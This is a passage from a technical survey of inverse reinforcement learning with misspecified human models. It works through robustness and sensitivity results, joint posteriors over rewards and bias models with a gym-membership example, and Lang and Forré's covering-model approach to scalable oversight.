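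They also suggest adding assumptions that behaviour cannot prove but most people would accept. For example, suppose someone at a spelling bee gets a letter wrong, swears, calls himself an idiot and looks at his feet. An observer who assumes that embarrassment is a sign of having failed at something one wanted to do can conclude that he wanted to spell the word correctly. With a few assumptions like this, a preference for simplicity becomes useful again.

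Inverse reinforcement learning already relies on assumptions of this sort. For example, the Boltzmann formula with a positive β rules out the perfect minimiser. The impossibility result is therefore mainly a warning against letting the observer choose freely among all human models. Giving the observer a list of candidate models helps only by excluding other models. If the list contains both the maximiser and the minimiser, with equal priors, R and −R end up equally probable.

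### Accurate predictions from the wrong wants

An observer with a list of sensible models cannot pick the right one just by checking their predictions. Steinhardt and Evans (2017), in *Model Mis-specification and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, argue that a model can predict a person's behaviour well and still give the observer a wrong account of what she wants. The observer can compare the predictions with her actions but cannot see her wants. A distorted reward function can then offset the error in a wrong model of the person, so that the predictions still match what she does.

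For example, the naive woman at the gym joins 73% of the time and, once inside, exercises 27% of the time. Suppose the observer wrongly assumes that she discounts exponentially with γ = 0.9. Her true rewards do not fit that model, since an exponential discounter with those rewards would almost always exercise. But the model predicts both percentages exactly if she gets 1 from joining, −1 from exercising and nothing from the benefits. The observer may then conclude that exercise has no benefits for her.

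The mistake shows up only when the situation changes. At a gym where the benefits came at the same time as the effort, exercising would be worth −16 + 30 = 14 to her and she would nearly always do it, but the observer would still predict a 27% chance that she exercises.

### How much error each human model tolerates

If a wrong model can fit perfectly, it matters which kinds of wrongness are harmless. Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give a precise definition. Let f be the human model that the observer assumes and g the way the person really behaves. Then f is *robust to misspecification* with g if:

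1. whenever f with reward function R₁ produces the same behaviour as g with R₂, the two reward functions are equivalent;
2. whenever f produces the same behaviour with two reward functions, those two are equivalent as well;
3. f can produce every behaviour that g can produce;
4. f and g are different.

The first condition, which is the important one, is that an observer who explains the person's behaviour with the wrong model still ends up with an acceptable reward function. The second is that the model also leads to an acceptable reward function when it is right. The third is that the person never behaves in a way the observer would consider impossible.

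Skalse and Abate use two meanings of "equivalent" for reward functions. The weaker requires two reward functions to have the same best policies, and the stronger requires them to rank all policies in the same order. Skalse and Abate apply both meanings to three common models of a person: strict optimality, Boltzmann rationality and *maximal causal entropy*, in which the person maximises reward plus a bonus for keeping her actions random. The maximal causal entropy model matches the whole-path formula when each action has only one possible outcome.

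| Assumed human model | Right best policies guaranteed if | Right ranking guaranteed if |
|---|---|---|
| Strict optimality | Never, if the model is wrong | Never |
| Maximal causal entropy | No simple condition known | Only the weight on randomness is wrong |
| Boltzmann rationality | The person might take any action, but the best ones are the most probable | Only β is wrong |

Boltzmann rationality is the most robust of the three models, and strict optimality is not robust to any error in the model. An observer who assumes Boltzmann rationality can find the best policy even if the exponential formula is false, as long as the person picks the best action more often than any other. A wrong β does even less harm, because it rescales the rewards and leaves the ranking of policies unchanged. These guarantees assume unlimited data. With only four choices, as in the earlier example with options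 A, B and C, a wrong β can still make the observer too confident.

The Boltzmann guarantee does not cover some plausible people. The naive woman at the gym is one, if the benchmark is an exponential discounter with γ = 0.9, because once inside she usually goes home when exercising would be best. A driver who follows the whole-path formula can be another. If two of the three routes to work share their first road, and the separate route is worth 0.5 more than either of them, then at β = 1 he still sets off on the shared road 55% of the time, because it leads to two routes. An observer who uses the action-by-action formula will conclude that the shared road is better and send him the wrong way. Confusing the two formulas can therefore reverse an inferred preference, even though they predicted the Pittsburgh taxi drivers' routes almost equally well.

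The same paper shows that almost no natural human model is robust to a wrong discount factor or to a wrong belief about what actions lead to. At the time, Skalse and Abate were not very worried about small errors of this kind, because their definition of robustness required exactly the same best policies, and they presumed that a nearly correct discount factor would give nearly the same ones.

### When the error is small

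A year later, Skalse and Abate (2024) tested that presumption in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* and found that it does not hold in general. They replaced the yes-or-no test with a distance between reward functions. To calculate it, they remove every part of each reward function that has no effect on how it ranks policies, such as potential shaping. They then scale what is left to a standard length and halve the distance between the results. The final distance is 0 when two reward functions rank all policies alike and 1 when they rank them in opposite orders. A small distance limits the regret from acting on one reward function when the other is true.

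By this measure, a human model whose predictions don't change under exponential potential shaping cannot guarantee an error below 0.5 if its discount factor is wrong at all. Suppose the person's discount factor γ is 0.91 and the observer assumes 0.90. Adding 910 to the reward for one step of a path and subtracting 1,000 from the next leaves the person's behaviour unchanged, but at γ = 0.90 it raises the path's value by 10, which may be enough to change the best plan. The observer infers the same reward function with or without the change, so the inference must be wrong in at least one of the two cases. Scaling up both amounts in proportion can make the discrepancy as large as one likes.

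An observer's wrong beliefs about the environment cause the same problem. Suppose a woman knows that her bus is late half the time, while the observer thinks it is late 40% of the time. Adding 50 to her reward for a punctual bus and subtracting 50 from her reward for a late one doesn't change her choices, but it makes the bus worth 10 more in the observer's calculations.

Another of their theorems concerns small errors in the behaviour itself, which might come from a slightly wrong model or from limited data. If a human model is continuous, meaning that behaviour never jumps when the rewards change slightly, then even a tiny error can lead to the wrong preferences being inferred. For example, at β = 1 a person who values A at 0.01 more than B picks A 50.25% of the time. If she valued B at 0.01 more instead, she would pick A 49.75% of the time, so an error of half a percentage point is enough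 to reverse the inferred preference.

Skalse and Abate consider this example of near-indifference not too worrying on its own. But setting a minimum size for the reward function does not remove the problem, because a reward function can consist mostly of potential shaping. Such a function may contain large numbers and still give the person almost no reason to prefer one action to another.

### When reward error stays in proportion to model error

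Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, reached a more hopeful conclusion. They describe the reward function by a parameter θ, which may be one number or several, and let the observer choose the θ that makes the data most probable. Reward error is the squared distance between the inferred θ and the true one. Model error is the *KL divergence*, which compares the person's real probabilities p with the assumed probabilities q:

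KL = Σ_a p(a) × ln(p(a) / q(a))

It is 0 when the two agree in every case.

The first theorem shows that when actions are continuous, for any data set and any human model, there is a person who differs from the model by as little as one likes but whose true θ is far from the inferred one. In the published version, the squared error exceeds half the squared width of the range of θ. That bound is too strong. If θ ranges from 0 to 1, the bound requires a squared error above 0.5, but an estimate of 0.5 has a squared error of at most 0.25. The construction does guarantee an error of about half the width.

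In one example, a person picks a number between 0 and 1. She prefers low numbers when θ is low and high numbers when θ is high. The observer sees her pick a single number close to 1 and infers that θ is close to 1. In fact θ is below 0.001, and when θ is that low, she is a billion times more likely than the model predicts to pick a number within a tiny interval around the one the observer saw. If the interval is a trillionth wide, the KL divergence between the model and her actual behaviour is only about 0.01.

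Hong and colleagues consider such a person unlikely in practice, and the example supports this. Her peculiarity lies exactly where the data happened to fall, as if someone had designed her after seeing the data. She would also pick a number in that interval only about six times in 10,000. The example also requires a continuous range of actions. If she chose between two options, a change large enough to mislead the observer this badly would produce a large KL divergence.

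The good news requires a condition called *strong log-concavity*. Take the logarithm of the probability of an action and plot it against θ. The curve must bend downwards everywhere, at a rate of at least some positive number c, so it can have only one peak. Hong and colleagues also assume that the true θ is the only one that best fits the data under the correct human model. Their bound is then:

average squared error in θ ≤ (2/c) × average KL divergence

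The average on the right covers only the states the person visits, and only at her true θ. The model may therefore be wrong about situations she never meets, or about people who want other things, without weakening the bound.

The published proof has a gap, because its last step treats an average over the person's real choices as if it were a KL divergence at the inferred θ. With unlimited data, a shorter argument gives the same result. The observer in effect picks the θ whose predictions are closest to the person's real behaviour. The predictions at the true θ differ from that behaviour by no more than the model error, and the chosen θ must fit at least as well. Since the fit gets worse at a guaranteed rate as θ moves away from the best value, the true θ must be close to the chosen one. This argument needs log-concavity only for the observer's model, so the person's real behaviour need not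 satisfy it.

Suppose A is worth θ and B is worth 0, with θ known to lie between −2 and 2. The true θ is 1 and the person's β is 1.2, but the observer assumes β = 1. The person picks A 76.9% of the time, while the model predicts 73.1%, so the KL divergence is 0.0037. The observer infers θ = 1.2, a squared error of 0.04. Since c is 0.105, the bound on the squared error is 0.07. If θ could lie anywhere between −5 and 5, c would fall to 0.0066 and the bound would rise to 1.1, which is much less useful.

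Hong and colleagues also work out how a wrong discount factor affects the model error. With |A| actions and rewards no larger than R_max, the average KL divergence is at most:

2 × |A| × R_max × |γ₁ − γ₂| / ((1 − γ₁)(1 − γ₂))

The limit shrinks to zero as the two discount factors get closer, but it can be far too loose to be reassuring. With five actions, rewards of up to 3, and discount factors of 0.98 and 0.97, it is 500. It also applies only to people who discount exponentially at the wrong rate, so it doesn't cover the preference reversals of hyperbolic discounters.

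Strong log-concavity is hard to satisfy when the person plans ahead. Hong and colleagues give a counterexample on a 3 × 3 grid, where the value of going up is θ or 10 − θ, whichever is larger. Going up is the best action if θ is at most 4 or at least 6, but not in between. Seeing the person go up is therefore evidence for both low and high values of θ, and a small error in the model could move the estimate from one range to the other. The same can happen whenever an action keeps several goals within reach and the person's later choice among them depends on what she wants.

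### The experiments

To test whether ordinary biases disrupt reward inference, Hong and colleagues first simulated people moving around three 8 × 4 grids. Each grid had a goal worth 3, a closer stopping place worth 1, and lava that trapped the person with no reward. Moves went in an unintended direction 30% of the time. The observer inferred the goal's value from 64 candidates between 1 and 4. Some simulated people underestimated the chance of slipping, so they headed for the goal too readily. Others discounted future rewards too steeply and settled for the stopping place. In all three grids, small errors in the observer's model of the person came with small errors in the inferred reward.

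The same pattern appeared in Lunar Lander, a video game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The observer had to infer the pad's horizontal position from 10,000 observations, and the simulated pilots either misjudged the effect of their engines or were still learning to fly.

Finally, the researchers collected games from 10 real players and trained a program to imitate the players, who tended to misjudge gravity and crash before moving far enough sideways. They started the observer with a model of a near-optimal pilot and gradually mixed in the imitation. As the mixture came closer to the players' behaviour, the reward error fell.

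These experiments make the adversarial construction look unrepresentative, but they were easy tests, partly because each had only one unknown number. In the test with real players, every improvement also moved the model directly towards the behaviour it was meant to match, because the imitation was part of the mixture. A researcher who adds one realistic bias to a human model but leaves out another can't assume that the model will move closer to the person's behaviour.

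### Why both conclusions can hold

Hong and colleagues measure the squared error in the inferred reward, while Skalse and Abate measure how badly it misranks policies. In the near-indifference example, mistaking a preference of 0.01 for one of −0.01 is a squared error of 0.0004, but it is the largest possible error by Skalse and Abate's measure. Conversely, if a person's β is 5 and the observer assumes 1, the observer infers a reward of 5 when the true reward is 1. The squared error is 16, but the inferred reward ranks policies correctly.

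Skalse and Abate's measure is more relevant to a robot that will act on the inferred reward. Hong and colleagues point out that some environments amplify small differences between reward functions, so their bound on the error in θ does not bound regret.

The larger difference is in which reward functions are possible. Hong and colleagues assume that only one fits best, and in their grids the observer already knows everything except the value of the goal. This rules out an alternative with 910 added in one place and 1,000 subtracted in another. Skalse and Abate allow any reward function in their main results and ask for a guarantee that covers all of them, so one bad pair breaks it. They acknowledge that this is a worst-case analysis and that a narrower set of reward functions could remove some bad pairs, as long as it still contains the true one.

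So a guarantee requires reliable limits on what the person might want, not just a more accurate human model. Those limits are realistic when a robot knows that a pilot is trying to land and only has to find out where. They are much harder to justify when the observer is trying to learn what a person wants from life in general.

### A person who is still learning

Some model errors fade with time. A person who is new to a task may choose badly at first because she does not yet know what she likes, and an observer who treats her as experienced will misread those early choices. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) study what an observer can infer about such a person when she sees her rewards as she acts but the observer sees only her actions.

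The first assumption is only that the person's average loss per step, compared with always taking the best option, shrinks towards zero. An observer can then work out what is best for her by assuming it is whatever she did last time. The total loss from following this rule exceeds her own by at most 1 when she faces the same choice again and again. But no method can guarantee to recover how much she values the other options. Someone who watches only thrillers may find comedies almost as good or may hate them, and her choices will be the same.

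In the second model studied by Abdel Sadek and colleagues, the person is noisier and so reveals more. She chooses according to the Boltzmann formula, using her current estimates of the rewards, which gradually approach the truth. The observer counts how often she has picked each option and calculates the rewards that would produce those frequencies. They prove that the average error of this method shrinks towards zero if the observer uses the right β and knows the rewards' total.

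For example, let A be worth 1 and B be worth 0, with β = 1. Suppose she chooses at random for her first 100 choices and picks A 73% of the time after that. If the frequencies match these probabilities, the observer estimates the difference in value between A and B as 0.47 after 200 choices and 0.99 after 10,000.

The effect of the early mistakes fades because her behaviour ends up matching the observer's model. But if a hyperbolic discounter never changes her habits, her later choices mislead the observer as much as her first ones.

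## How several models of a person are combined in one calculation

An observer who does not trust any single model of a person can list several and calculate a probability for each pair of reward function and human model.

### The joint posterior

Let m stand for a human model, such as "discounts hyperbolically, naive, β = 1". Bayes' theorem then gives a *joint posterior* over rewards and models:

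P(R, m | data) ∝ P(data | R, m) × P(R | m) × P(m)

P(m) is the prior probability of the human model, and P(R | m) is the prior probability of the reward function if that model is true. Often P(R | m) is the same for every m. To find out what the person wants, the observer adds up the probabilities of all the pairs that contain the same reward function:

P(R | data) = Σ_m P(R, m | data)

The result is a weighted average of the answers the observer would get from each human model alone. Each model's weight is P(m | data), which depends on the model's prior probability and on how well it predicted the data, averaged over the reward functions it could be paired with.

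The idea dates back to at least 2011, when *Preference elicitation and inverse reinforcement learning* used a joint prior over reward functions and policies. *Building Second-Order Mental Models for Human-Robot Interaction* (2019) applied the sum to people working alongside a robot, with m as what the person believes about the robot. Summing over a short list of possible beliefs gives the probability of each goal the person might have.

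*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) includes discounting. Its joint posterior covers a person's utilities, her beliefs about the world, how noisy her choices are, her discount parameter k, and whether she is naive or sophisticated about her discounting or doesn't discount. In one example, someone eats at a doughnut shop on two outings and at a vegetarian café on a third. A model without time inconsistency infers that she prefers doughnuts and treats the café visit as noise. The joint posterior gives a probability of 0.59 that she prefers the café, because she may have gone to the doughnut shop only when she was close enough to be tempted.

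*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts, 2026) estimates five behavioural parameters along with the preferences: β, a discount factor, the chance of looking only one step ahead, a tendency to repeat the last action, and a rate of purely random choices. The subjects are language models playing games about shared resources, so the results are not evidence about people, but the method would be the same for them. A player that contributes little to a common fund may put little weight on others' payoffs, discount future benefits or fail to plan for them. The joint posterior gives each explanation a probability, and evidence for one lowers the probability of the others.

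Some explanations fit a person's behaviour about equally well, so only the prior can separate them. Wei, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *A Bayesian Approach to Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, infer both a person's reward function and her beliefs about what her actions lead to. A woman who waits for a bus may care a lot about catching it, or she may be too optimistic about when it will come. Wei and colleagues use a prior that favours accurate beliefs, and a number λ sets how strongly it does so. They say this reduces the ambiguity only to some extent.

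The researcher also has to choose which parts of the human model to infer and which to fix in advance, as in *Inverse Decision Modeling* (Jarrett, Hüyük and van der Schaar, 2021). If nothing is fixed, Armstrong and Mindermann's impossibility result applies, and the observer can learn nothing from behaviour about what the person wants. Fixing everything except the reward leaves the observer with only one human model.

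### The gym as a worked example

The following illustration uses Skalse and Abate's gym with made-up candidates, and is not a published result. A woman buys a membership and then goes home without exercising. The observer considers two reward functions:

- "Fitness" has the original rewards: −1 for joining, −16 for exercising, 30 for the benefits and 0 for going home.
- "Shopping" gives 1 for joining, −16 for exercising, and 0 for the benefits and for going home.

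The observer also considers two human models, exponential discounting with γ = 0.9 and naive hyperbolic discounting with k = 1. Both use the Boltzmann formula with β = 1, and each of the four pairs starts with a probability of 1/4.

Going home always has a Q-value of 0, so the probability of any other action with Q-value q is 1/(1 + exp(−q)). Under exponential discounting and "fitness", exercising has a Q-value of −16 + 0.9 × 30 = 11 and joining has a Q-value of −1 + 0.9 × 11 = 8.9. A woman with this discounting and goal would almost certainly join, but the chance that she would then go home is 1/(1 + exp(11)) = 0.000017. The table shows the same calculation for all four pairs.

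| Human model | Reward function | Q of joining | Q of exercising | Chance of joining | Chance of then going home | Likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | Fitness | 8.9 | 11 | 0.9999 | 0.000017 | 0.000017 |
| Exponential | Shopping | 1 | −16 | 0.731 | 1.000 | 0.731 |
| Naive hyperbolic | Fitness | 1 | −1 | 0.731 | 0.731 | 0.534 |
| Naive hyperbolic | Shopping | 1 | −16 | 0.731 | 1.000 | 0.731 |

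An observer who uses only one human model compares two of the rows:

- exponential: P(fitness) = 0.000017 / (0.000017 + 0.731) = 0.00002
- naive hyperbolic: P(fitness) = 0.534 / (0.534 + 0.731) = 0.42

With both models on the list, the observer adds up the rows for each reward function:

P(fitness) = (0.000017 + 0.534) / (0.000017 + 0.534 + 0.731 + 0.731) = 0.27

This is more than 0.21, the plain average of 0.00002 and 0.42, because the hyperbolic model predicted the episode better, so its weight rose from 0.50 to 0.63.

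Suppose the woman remarks that she wishes she were fitter, and that she is four times as likely to say this under "fitness" as under "shopping", whichever way she discounts. The odds of "fitness" rise from 0.27/0.73 = 0.37 to 1.46, which is a probability of 0.59. The weight of the hyperbolic model also rises, from 0.63 to 0.80. The remark had nothing to do with discounting, but it has this effect because hyperbolic discounting is the only explanation on the list for why she would go home if she wanted to be fit.

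The remark makes almost no difference to an observer who assumes exponential discounting. It raises that observer's probability for "fitness" from 0.00002 to 0.00009, and it would take eight independent remarks of this kind to get it above one half. In this example, the longer list helps mainly by keeping the observer open to later evidence.

### More episodes and the value of β

One might expect the combined answer to improve as the observer sees more episodes. Suppose instead that there is no remark, and the woman joins and goes home ten times in a row. The likelihoods are now the tenth powers of those in the table:

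- exponential and "fitness": effectively 0
- naive hyperbolic and "fitness": 0.534¹⁰ = 0.0019
- "shopping" under either model: 0.731¹⁰ = 0.0436

The combined probability of "fitness" falls to 0.0019 / (0.0019 + 2 × 0.0436) = 0.02. The hyperbolic model alone gives 0.0019 / (0.0019 + 0.0436) = 0.04, so the exponential model is not the main reason for the fall. At β = 1, a naive woman who wants to be fit would still be expected to exercise on 27% of her visits, but she has not exercised on any of her ten visits so far.

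At β = 5 she would give in to her impatience much more reliably. She would join 99.3% of the time and then go home 99.3% of the time, so the likelihood of ten such episodes is 0.874 under "fitness" and 0.935 under "shopping". Under the hyperbolic model alone, the probability of "fitness" is then 0.874 / (0.874 + 0.935) = 0.48. The episodes are therefore almost uninformative, although they looked like strong evidence against "fitness" at β = 1.

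An observer who is unsure about β can include both values in the calculation. With two discounting models, two values of β and equal priors, the probability of "fitness" after ten episodes is 0.31 instead of 0.02. In this example, adding a second value of β helps the observer more than adding a second kind of discounting. This raises the question of which uncertainties matter most for a given person.

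The calculation also assumes that one human model applies to all ten episodes. A woman might instead be patient on some days and impatient on others. If she is equally likely to be patient or impatient each day, the observer should average the two models' likelihoods within each episode before multiplying across episodes. With β = 1, the likelihood of "fitness" is then 0.267¹⁰, and its probability after ten episodes falls to 0.00004. For a single episode, both methods give a probability of 0.27. Abels and colleagues use the second method for short-sightedness, letting a player look one step ahead on some decisions and plan fully on others.

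### Other ways of using several models

Summing over models takes a lot of computation. The simplest alternative is to use only the human model that fits best. If one model keeps predicting better than the rest, its weight in the joint posterior approaches 1, so with enough data the two methods agree.

Choosing a single model is nearly arbitrary when there is little data or the models predict equally well. After the first gym episode, the observer would choose hyperbolic discounting, with a weight of 0.63. After ten episodes at β = 1, that weight has dropped to 0.51, because the two models make the same predictions about a woman who likes shopping. Real data can also fail to distinguish between models. *Bias or Optimality?* (2025) fitted two kinds of model to people who were learning by trial and error which option paid best. In one, people learn rationally, updating their beliefs by Bayes'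 theorem. In the other, they are biased and give too much weight to results that confirm their earlier choices. Both kinds fitted fairly well.

An observer might instead choose the single most probable pair, as Wei and colleagues do. In the gym after one episode, the two "shopping" pairs tie at 0.37 each, and choosing either one discards a 27% chance that she wants to be fit. A full posterior retains that chance, and *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives two reasons for wanting one. A robot can use it to choose plans that do reasonably well under all the likely rewards, and to collect more data where the uncertainty matters.

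#### Averaging the rewards

Another shortcut is to infer a reward function under each human model and average them. *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) describes averaging as a standard way to summarise a posterior under one human model. But with several human models, the rewards may not be in comparable units.

Choices under the Boltzmann formula depend on β times the reward, so a model that assumes a noisier person (a lower β) has to infer larger differences in reward to explain the same choices. Suppose a model with β = 0.1 implies that going to the gym is worth 10 more to a woman than staying at home, and another with β = 5 implies that staying at home is worth 0.2 more. In both cases β times the difference is 1, so the first model implies a tendency to go to the gym that is as strong as the tendency to stay at home implied by the second.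 The plain average of the rewards still favours the gym by 4.9, only because the first model assumes more noise.

Abels and colleagues avoid this by requiring the sizes of the main preference weights to add up to 1, which fixes the scale while β is free to vary. The joint posterior needs a similar convention once a robot acts on it, because expected rewards, unlike probabilities, can be added across models only if they share a unit. In the gym example, the reward functions are written in the same units from the start. This is an assumption about the woman that cannot be confirmed from her choices alone.

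#### Acting for the average or for the worst case

Suppose a robot can arrange any of three outcomes for the woman, and values each by adding up her rewards without discounting.

| Outcome | Fitness | Shopping |
|---|---|---|
| Join and exercise | 13 | −15 |
| Join and go home | −1 | 1 |
| Stay at home | 0 | 0 |

When the probability of "fitness" is 0.27, exercising is worth 0.27 × 13 − 0.73 × 15 = −7.5 on average, and joining and going home is worth about 0.5, so the robot should let her join and go home. After the remark, the probability rises to 0.59, exercising is worth 1.6 and joining and going home is worth −0.2, so the robot should help her exercise.

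A robot that acts for the worst case chooses the outcome whose lowest value is highest. It keeps her at home, where the lowest value is 0. It would do the same if the probability of "fitness" were 0.99, because this rule doesn't use the probabilities of the reward functions. The choice is therefore very sensitive to which reward functions are on the list, and a single absurd one under which exercise is a disaster can permanently rule out exercise.

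Some rules fall between the average and the worst case. *Scalable Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2021) cites work that uses a distribution over rewards to optimise *conditional value-at-risk*, the average over some worst fraction of cases. This equals the ordinary average when the fraction includes every case, and approaches the worst case as the fraction shrinks towards zero. After the remark, the average value of exercising over the worst half of cases is −9.7, so a robot that uses this fraction keeps the woman at home. If it uses the worst 95%, the value is 1.0 and the robot helps her exercise. The fraction expresses how much harm the robot may risk for a likely benefit, and data about her discounting can't determine it.

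### A guarantee about predictions

The joint posterior has one strong guarantee, which holds whatever the person does. It concerns *log loss*, which is −ln of the probability the observer gave to what then happened. The loss is close to zero for a confident correct prediction and large for a confident wrong one.

Let each pair i on the list have a prior probability w_i, and let P_i(data) be the probability it gives to everything the person did. Before each episode, the observer averages the predictions of all the pairs, weighted by their current posterior probabilities. By the rules of probability, the product of these predictions over all the episodes is:

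P_mix(data) = Σ_i w_i × P_i(data)

No term in this sum is negative, so the whole sum is at least as large as any one term:

P_mix(data) ≥ w_i × P_i(data)

Taking −ln of both sides turns the products into sums and reverses the inequality:

total log loss of the mixture ≤ total log loss of pair i + ln(1/w_i)

This is true for every pair, including the one that turns out to be best. In the gym at β = 1, the mixture gives ten identical episodes a probability of 0.0223, a log loss of 3.80. The best pair gives them 0.0436, a log loss of 3.13. The excess is 0.67, below the limit of ln 4 = 1.39. The limit doesn't grow with the number of episodes, so the average excess per episode shrinks towards zero. The limit grows slowly with the number of pairs, and with a million equally likely pairs it is 13.8.

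### Why good predictions don't guarantee the right reward

The guarantee covers only the observer's predictions. Suppose the list has two pairs, both with β = 1. The true pair is the naive woman with the "fitness" rewards. The false pair is the exponential discounter described earlier, who behaves identically but gets no reward from the benefits of exercise.

Every episode has the same likelihood under both pairs, so the pairs' probabilities never change. If the false pair has a prior probability of 0.9, its posterior probability is still 0.9 after a thousand episodes. The observer remains 90% confident that exercise doesn't benefit the woman, even though the mixture's excess log loss is zero throughout.

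*On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (2019) faces the same difficulty when it trains a program to learn the human model and the reward together. One of its remedies is to learn the human model first, from tasks with known rewards, and then use that model on tasks with unknown rewards. For the joint posterior, this would mean basing P(m) on evidence from other tasks. This remedy works only if the person has the same biases in both kinds of task.

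### When every model on the list is wrong

Suppose that no pair on the list describes the person exactly. Let p be the true probabilities of what the person does in an episode and q_i the probabilities that pair i predicts. If the episodes are independent and the list is finite, the law of large numbers gives:

(1/n) × ln(odds of pair i against pair j after n episodes) → KL(p, q_j) − KL(p, q_i)

If pair i has a smaller KL divergence from the person's real behaviour than another pair, its odds against that pair grow exponentially with the number of observations. The posterior therefore concentrates on the pair that predicts her behaviour best, or stays divided among the best pairs if their predictions are identical. This happens even when every pair is wrong, and regardless of how close each pair's reward function is to hers.

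For example, suppose the woman has the "fitness" rewards and is a naive hyperbolic discounter with β = 5, but all four pairs on the observer's list have β = 1. One pair has the correct rewards and discounting, and only its β is wrong. Its expected log loss is 0.64 per episode, compared with 0.43 for the two "shopping" pairs. On average, each episode multiplies the odds of "fitness" by exp(−0.21) = 0.81, so the observer becomes certain that she likes shopping.

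Skalse and Abate found that a wrong β does not change the inferred ranking of policies when the observer can scale the rewards up or down to compensate. The observer cannot do that here, because the list contains only two reward functions and neither is "fitness" multiplied by five. A short list of rewards can therefore make an otherwise harmless error in the human model serious.

### Covering the true model instead of matching it

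These failures suggest that the observer needs an exact human model, which nobody has. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, prove that something weaker can be enough. They study a person who scores the behaviour of an AI system but may misunderstand what it did. They assume that she judges behaviour by its features, such as whether a piece of computer code is simple or contains a security hole:

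- true value = Σ (how much of each feature is present) × (reward for that feature)
- her score = Σ (how much of each feature she believes is present) × (reward for that feature)

The observer knows the person's scores and wants to find the true values. If it knows how her beliefs depend on what she sees, it can attribute each score to the behaviour she thought she saw. In one of Lang and Forré's examples, she scores four blocks of code and overlooks a security hole in one of them. She sees no hole in the others, so her scores would be the same whether she hated or loved security holes. If the observer adds a fifth block with a hole that she notices, it can work out the reward for every feature from her scores, even though she still misjudges the earlier block. Lang and Forré call a model *complete* if her scores leave no such ambiguity about the true values.

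One model *covers* another if, for every reward the second model allows, the first allows one that produces the same true values and the same scores. The covering model may describe the person's thinking differently. Lang and Forré's Theorem 3.2 shows that if a model covers the true one, the right values are among those that fit her scores. If the covering model is also complete, only the right values fit, and the observer can find them without knowing the true model.

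The drawback is that a covering model leaves at least as much ambiguity as the true one, and possibly more. Lang and Forré illustrate this with a robot hand that should press a button on a 2 × 2 grid, while the evaluator watches from below and cannot see which row things are in. She thinks only about whether the hand and the button are in the same square, side by side or diagonally opposite. A model that includes all 16 placements covers hers, and it is complete if it requires rotated and mirrored placements to have equal rewards. Without that requirement, it still covers her model but also allows a reward of 1 for pressing in one placement and −1 in its mirror image. The two placements look the same from below, so her scores are not enough to rule out these rewards.

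To build a covering model in practice, Lang and Forré propose using a large AI model's internal representations as the features. To imitate the evaluator's beliefs, they would prompt the model to think as she would, or use an earlier, less capable version of it. They call this the most speculative part of their proposal, and the paper contains no experiments. The theory also requires exact covering and assumes that value is a weighted sum of features. It addresses mistaken beliefs about an AI system's behaviour but does not model how a person chooses her own actions.

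The idea still helps in deciding what to put on a list of human models. In the gym, a naive woman with β = 1 and all the "fitness" rewards multiplied by five would behave the same way as the woman whose β is 5, and would rank every plan in the same order. The observer who assumed β = 1 therefore doesn't need to discover her β. If the observer adds five-times versions of both reward functions, the list covers her, up to the scale of her rewards. Ten identical episodes then give "fitness", at either scale, a probability of 0.31, the same as when the observer put β = 5 on the list. The posterior will eventually settle on "fitness", but the decisive evidence comes only when she exercises, about once in 150 episodes.

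## Simulated people with known biases

Proofs can show how badly a wrong human model might mislead an observer, but not how badly ordinary biases actually do. Measuring that requires comparing the inferred reward function with the true one, which nobody knows for a real person. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) explain in *Human irrationality* that asking people would not solve the problem, because researchers would need another human model to decide how far to trust the answers, and they would never find out if that model were wrong. Real people also have several biases at once, and an experimenter cannot give a volunteer just one.

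Researchers therefore write programs that act like people with a known reward function and a known bias. These simulations show what would follow if people had a certain bias, but not whether people have it or how strongly.

### Eight biases in one equation

Chan and colleagues start from the *Bellman update*, the standard way to calculate how much a state is worth:

new V(s) = max_a Σ_s′ P(s′ | s, a) × (R + γ × V(s′))

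The update calculates each action's Q-value from the transition probabilities P and the current estimates of V, and keeps the highest. Repeating it until the values converge gives the optimal policy. Each bias changes one part of this calculation.

| Bias | Change to the update |
|---|---|
| Boltzmann noise | Instead of the maximum, an average over actions weighted by exp(β × value) |
| Illusion of control | P becomes Pⁿ, rescaled to add up to 1 |
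| Optimism or pessimism | P becomes P × exp(ω × (R + γV)), rescaled to add up to 1 |
| Prospect bias | A gain R becomes log(1 + R), and a loss becomes −c × log(1 + size of loss) |
| Extremal bias | R + γV becomes the larger of R and (1 − α)R + αV, so the peak matters more than the total |
| Myopic discounting | A lower γ |
| Short horizon | Only h updates, so rewards further away count for nothing |
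| Hyperbolic discounting | R + γV becomes (R + V)/(1 + kV) |

The second number in each formula sets the strength of the bias. For example, if an action has two equally likely outcomes and one is worth 1 more than the other, an optimist with ω = 3.16 believes the better outcome has a 96% chance. The Boltzmann agent differs slightly from the one in the standard formula because the average takes her own future mistakes into account.

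The hyperbolic update also differs from the 1/(1 + kt) rule that the woman at the gym followed. Repeating the update for a single reward R that is t steps away gives a value of R/(1 + kRt), so large rewards lose value faster than small ones. *Discounting of reward sequences* (Zarr, Alexander and Brown, 2014) gives a version with a scaling factor that prevents this, but Chan and colleagues leave the factor out.

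Without it, waiting never reverses a preference between two delayed rewards. The reciprocal of a reward's value is 1/R + kt, so bringing both rewards ten days closer lowers both reciprocals by the same amount and preserves their order. With k = 1 per day, the agent prefers $100 to $110 a day later, whether the choice is a month away or immediate. In the gym example, an agent with k = 1 would value exercising at 14/31 = 0.45 once inside, but would value joining at −0.38 and so stay at home. The naive woman joins but then doesn't exercise. Chan and colleagues' results for this agent are therefore no evidence about naive, sophisticated or resolute discounters.

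### When a bias reveals more

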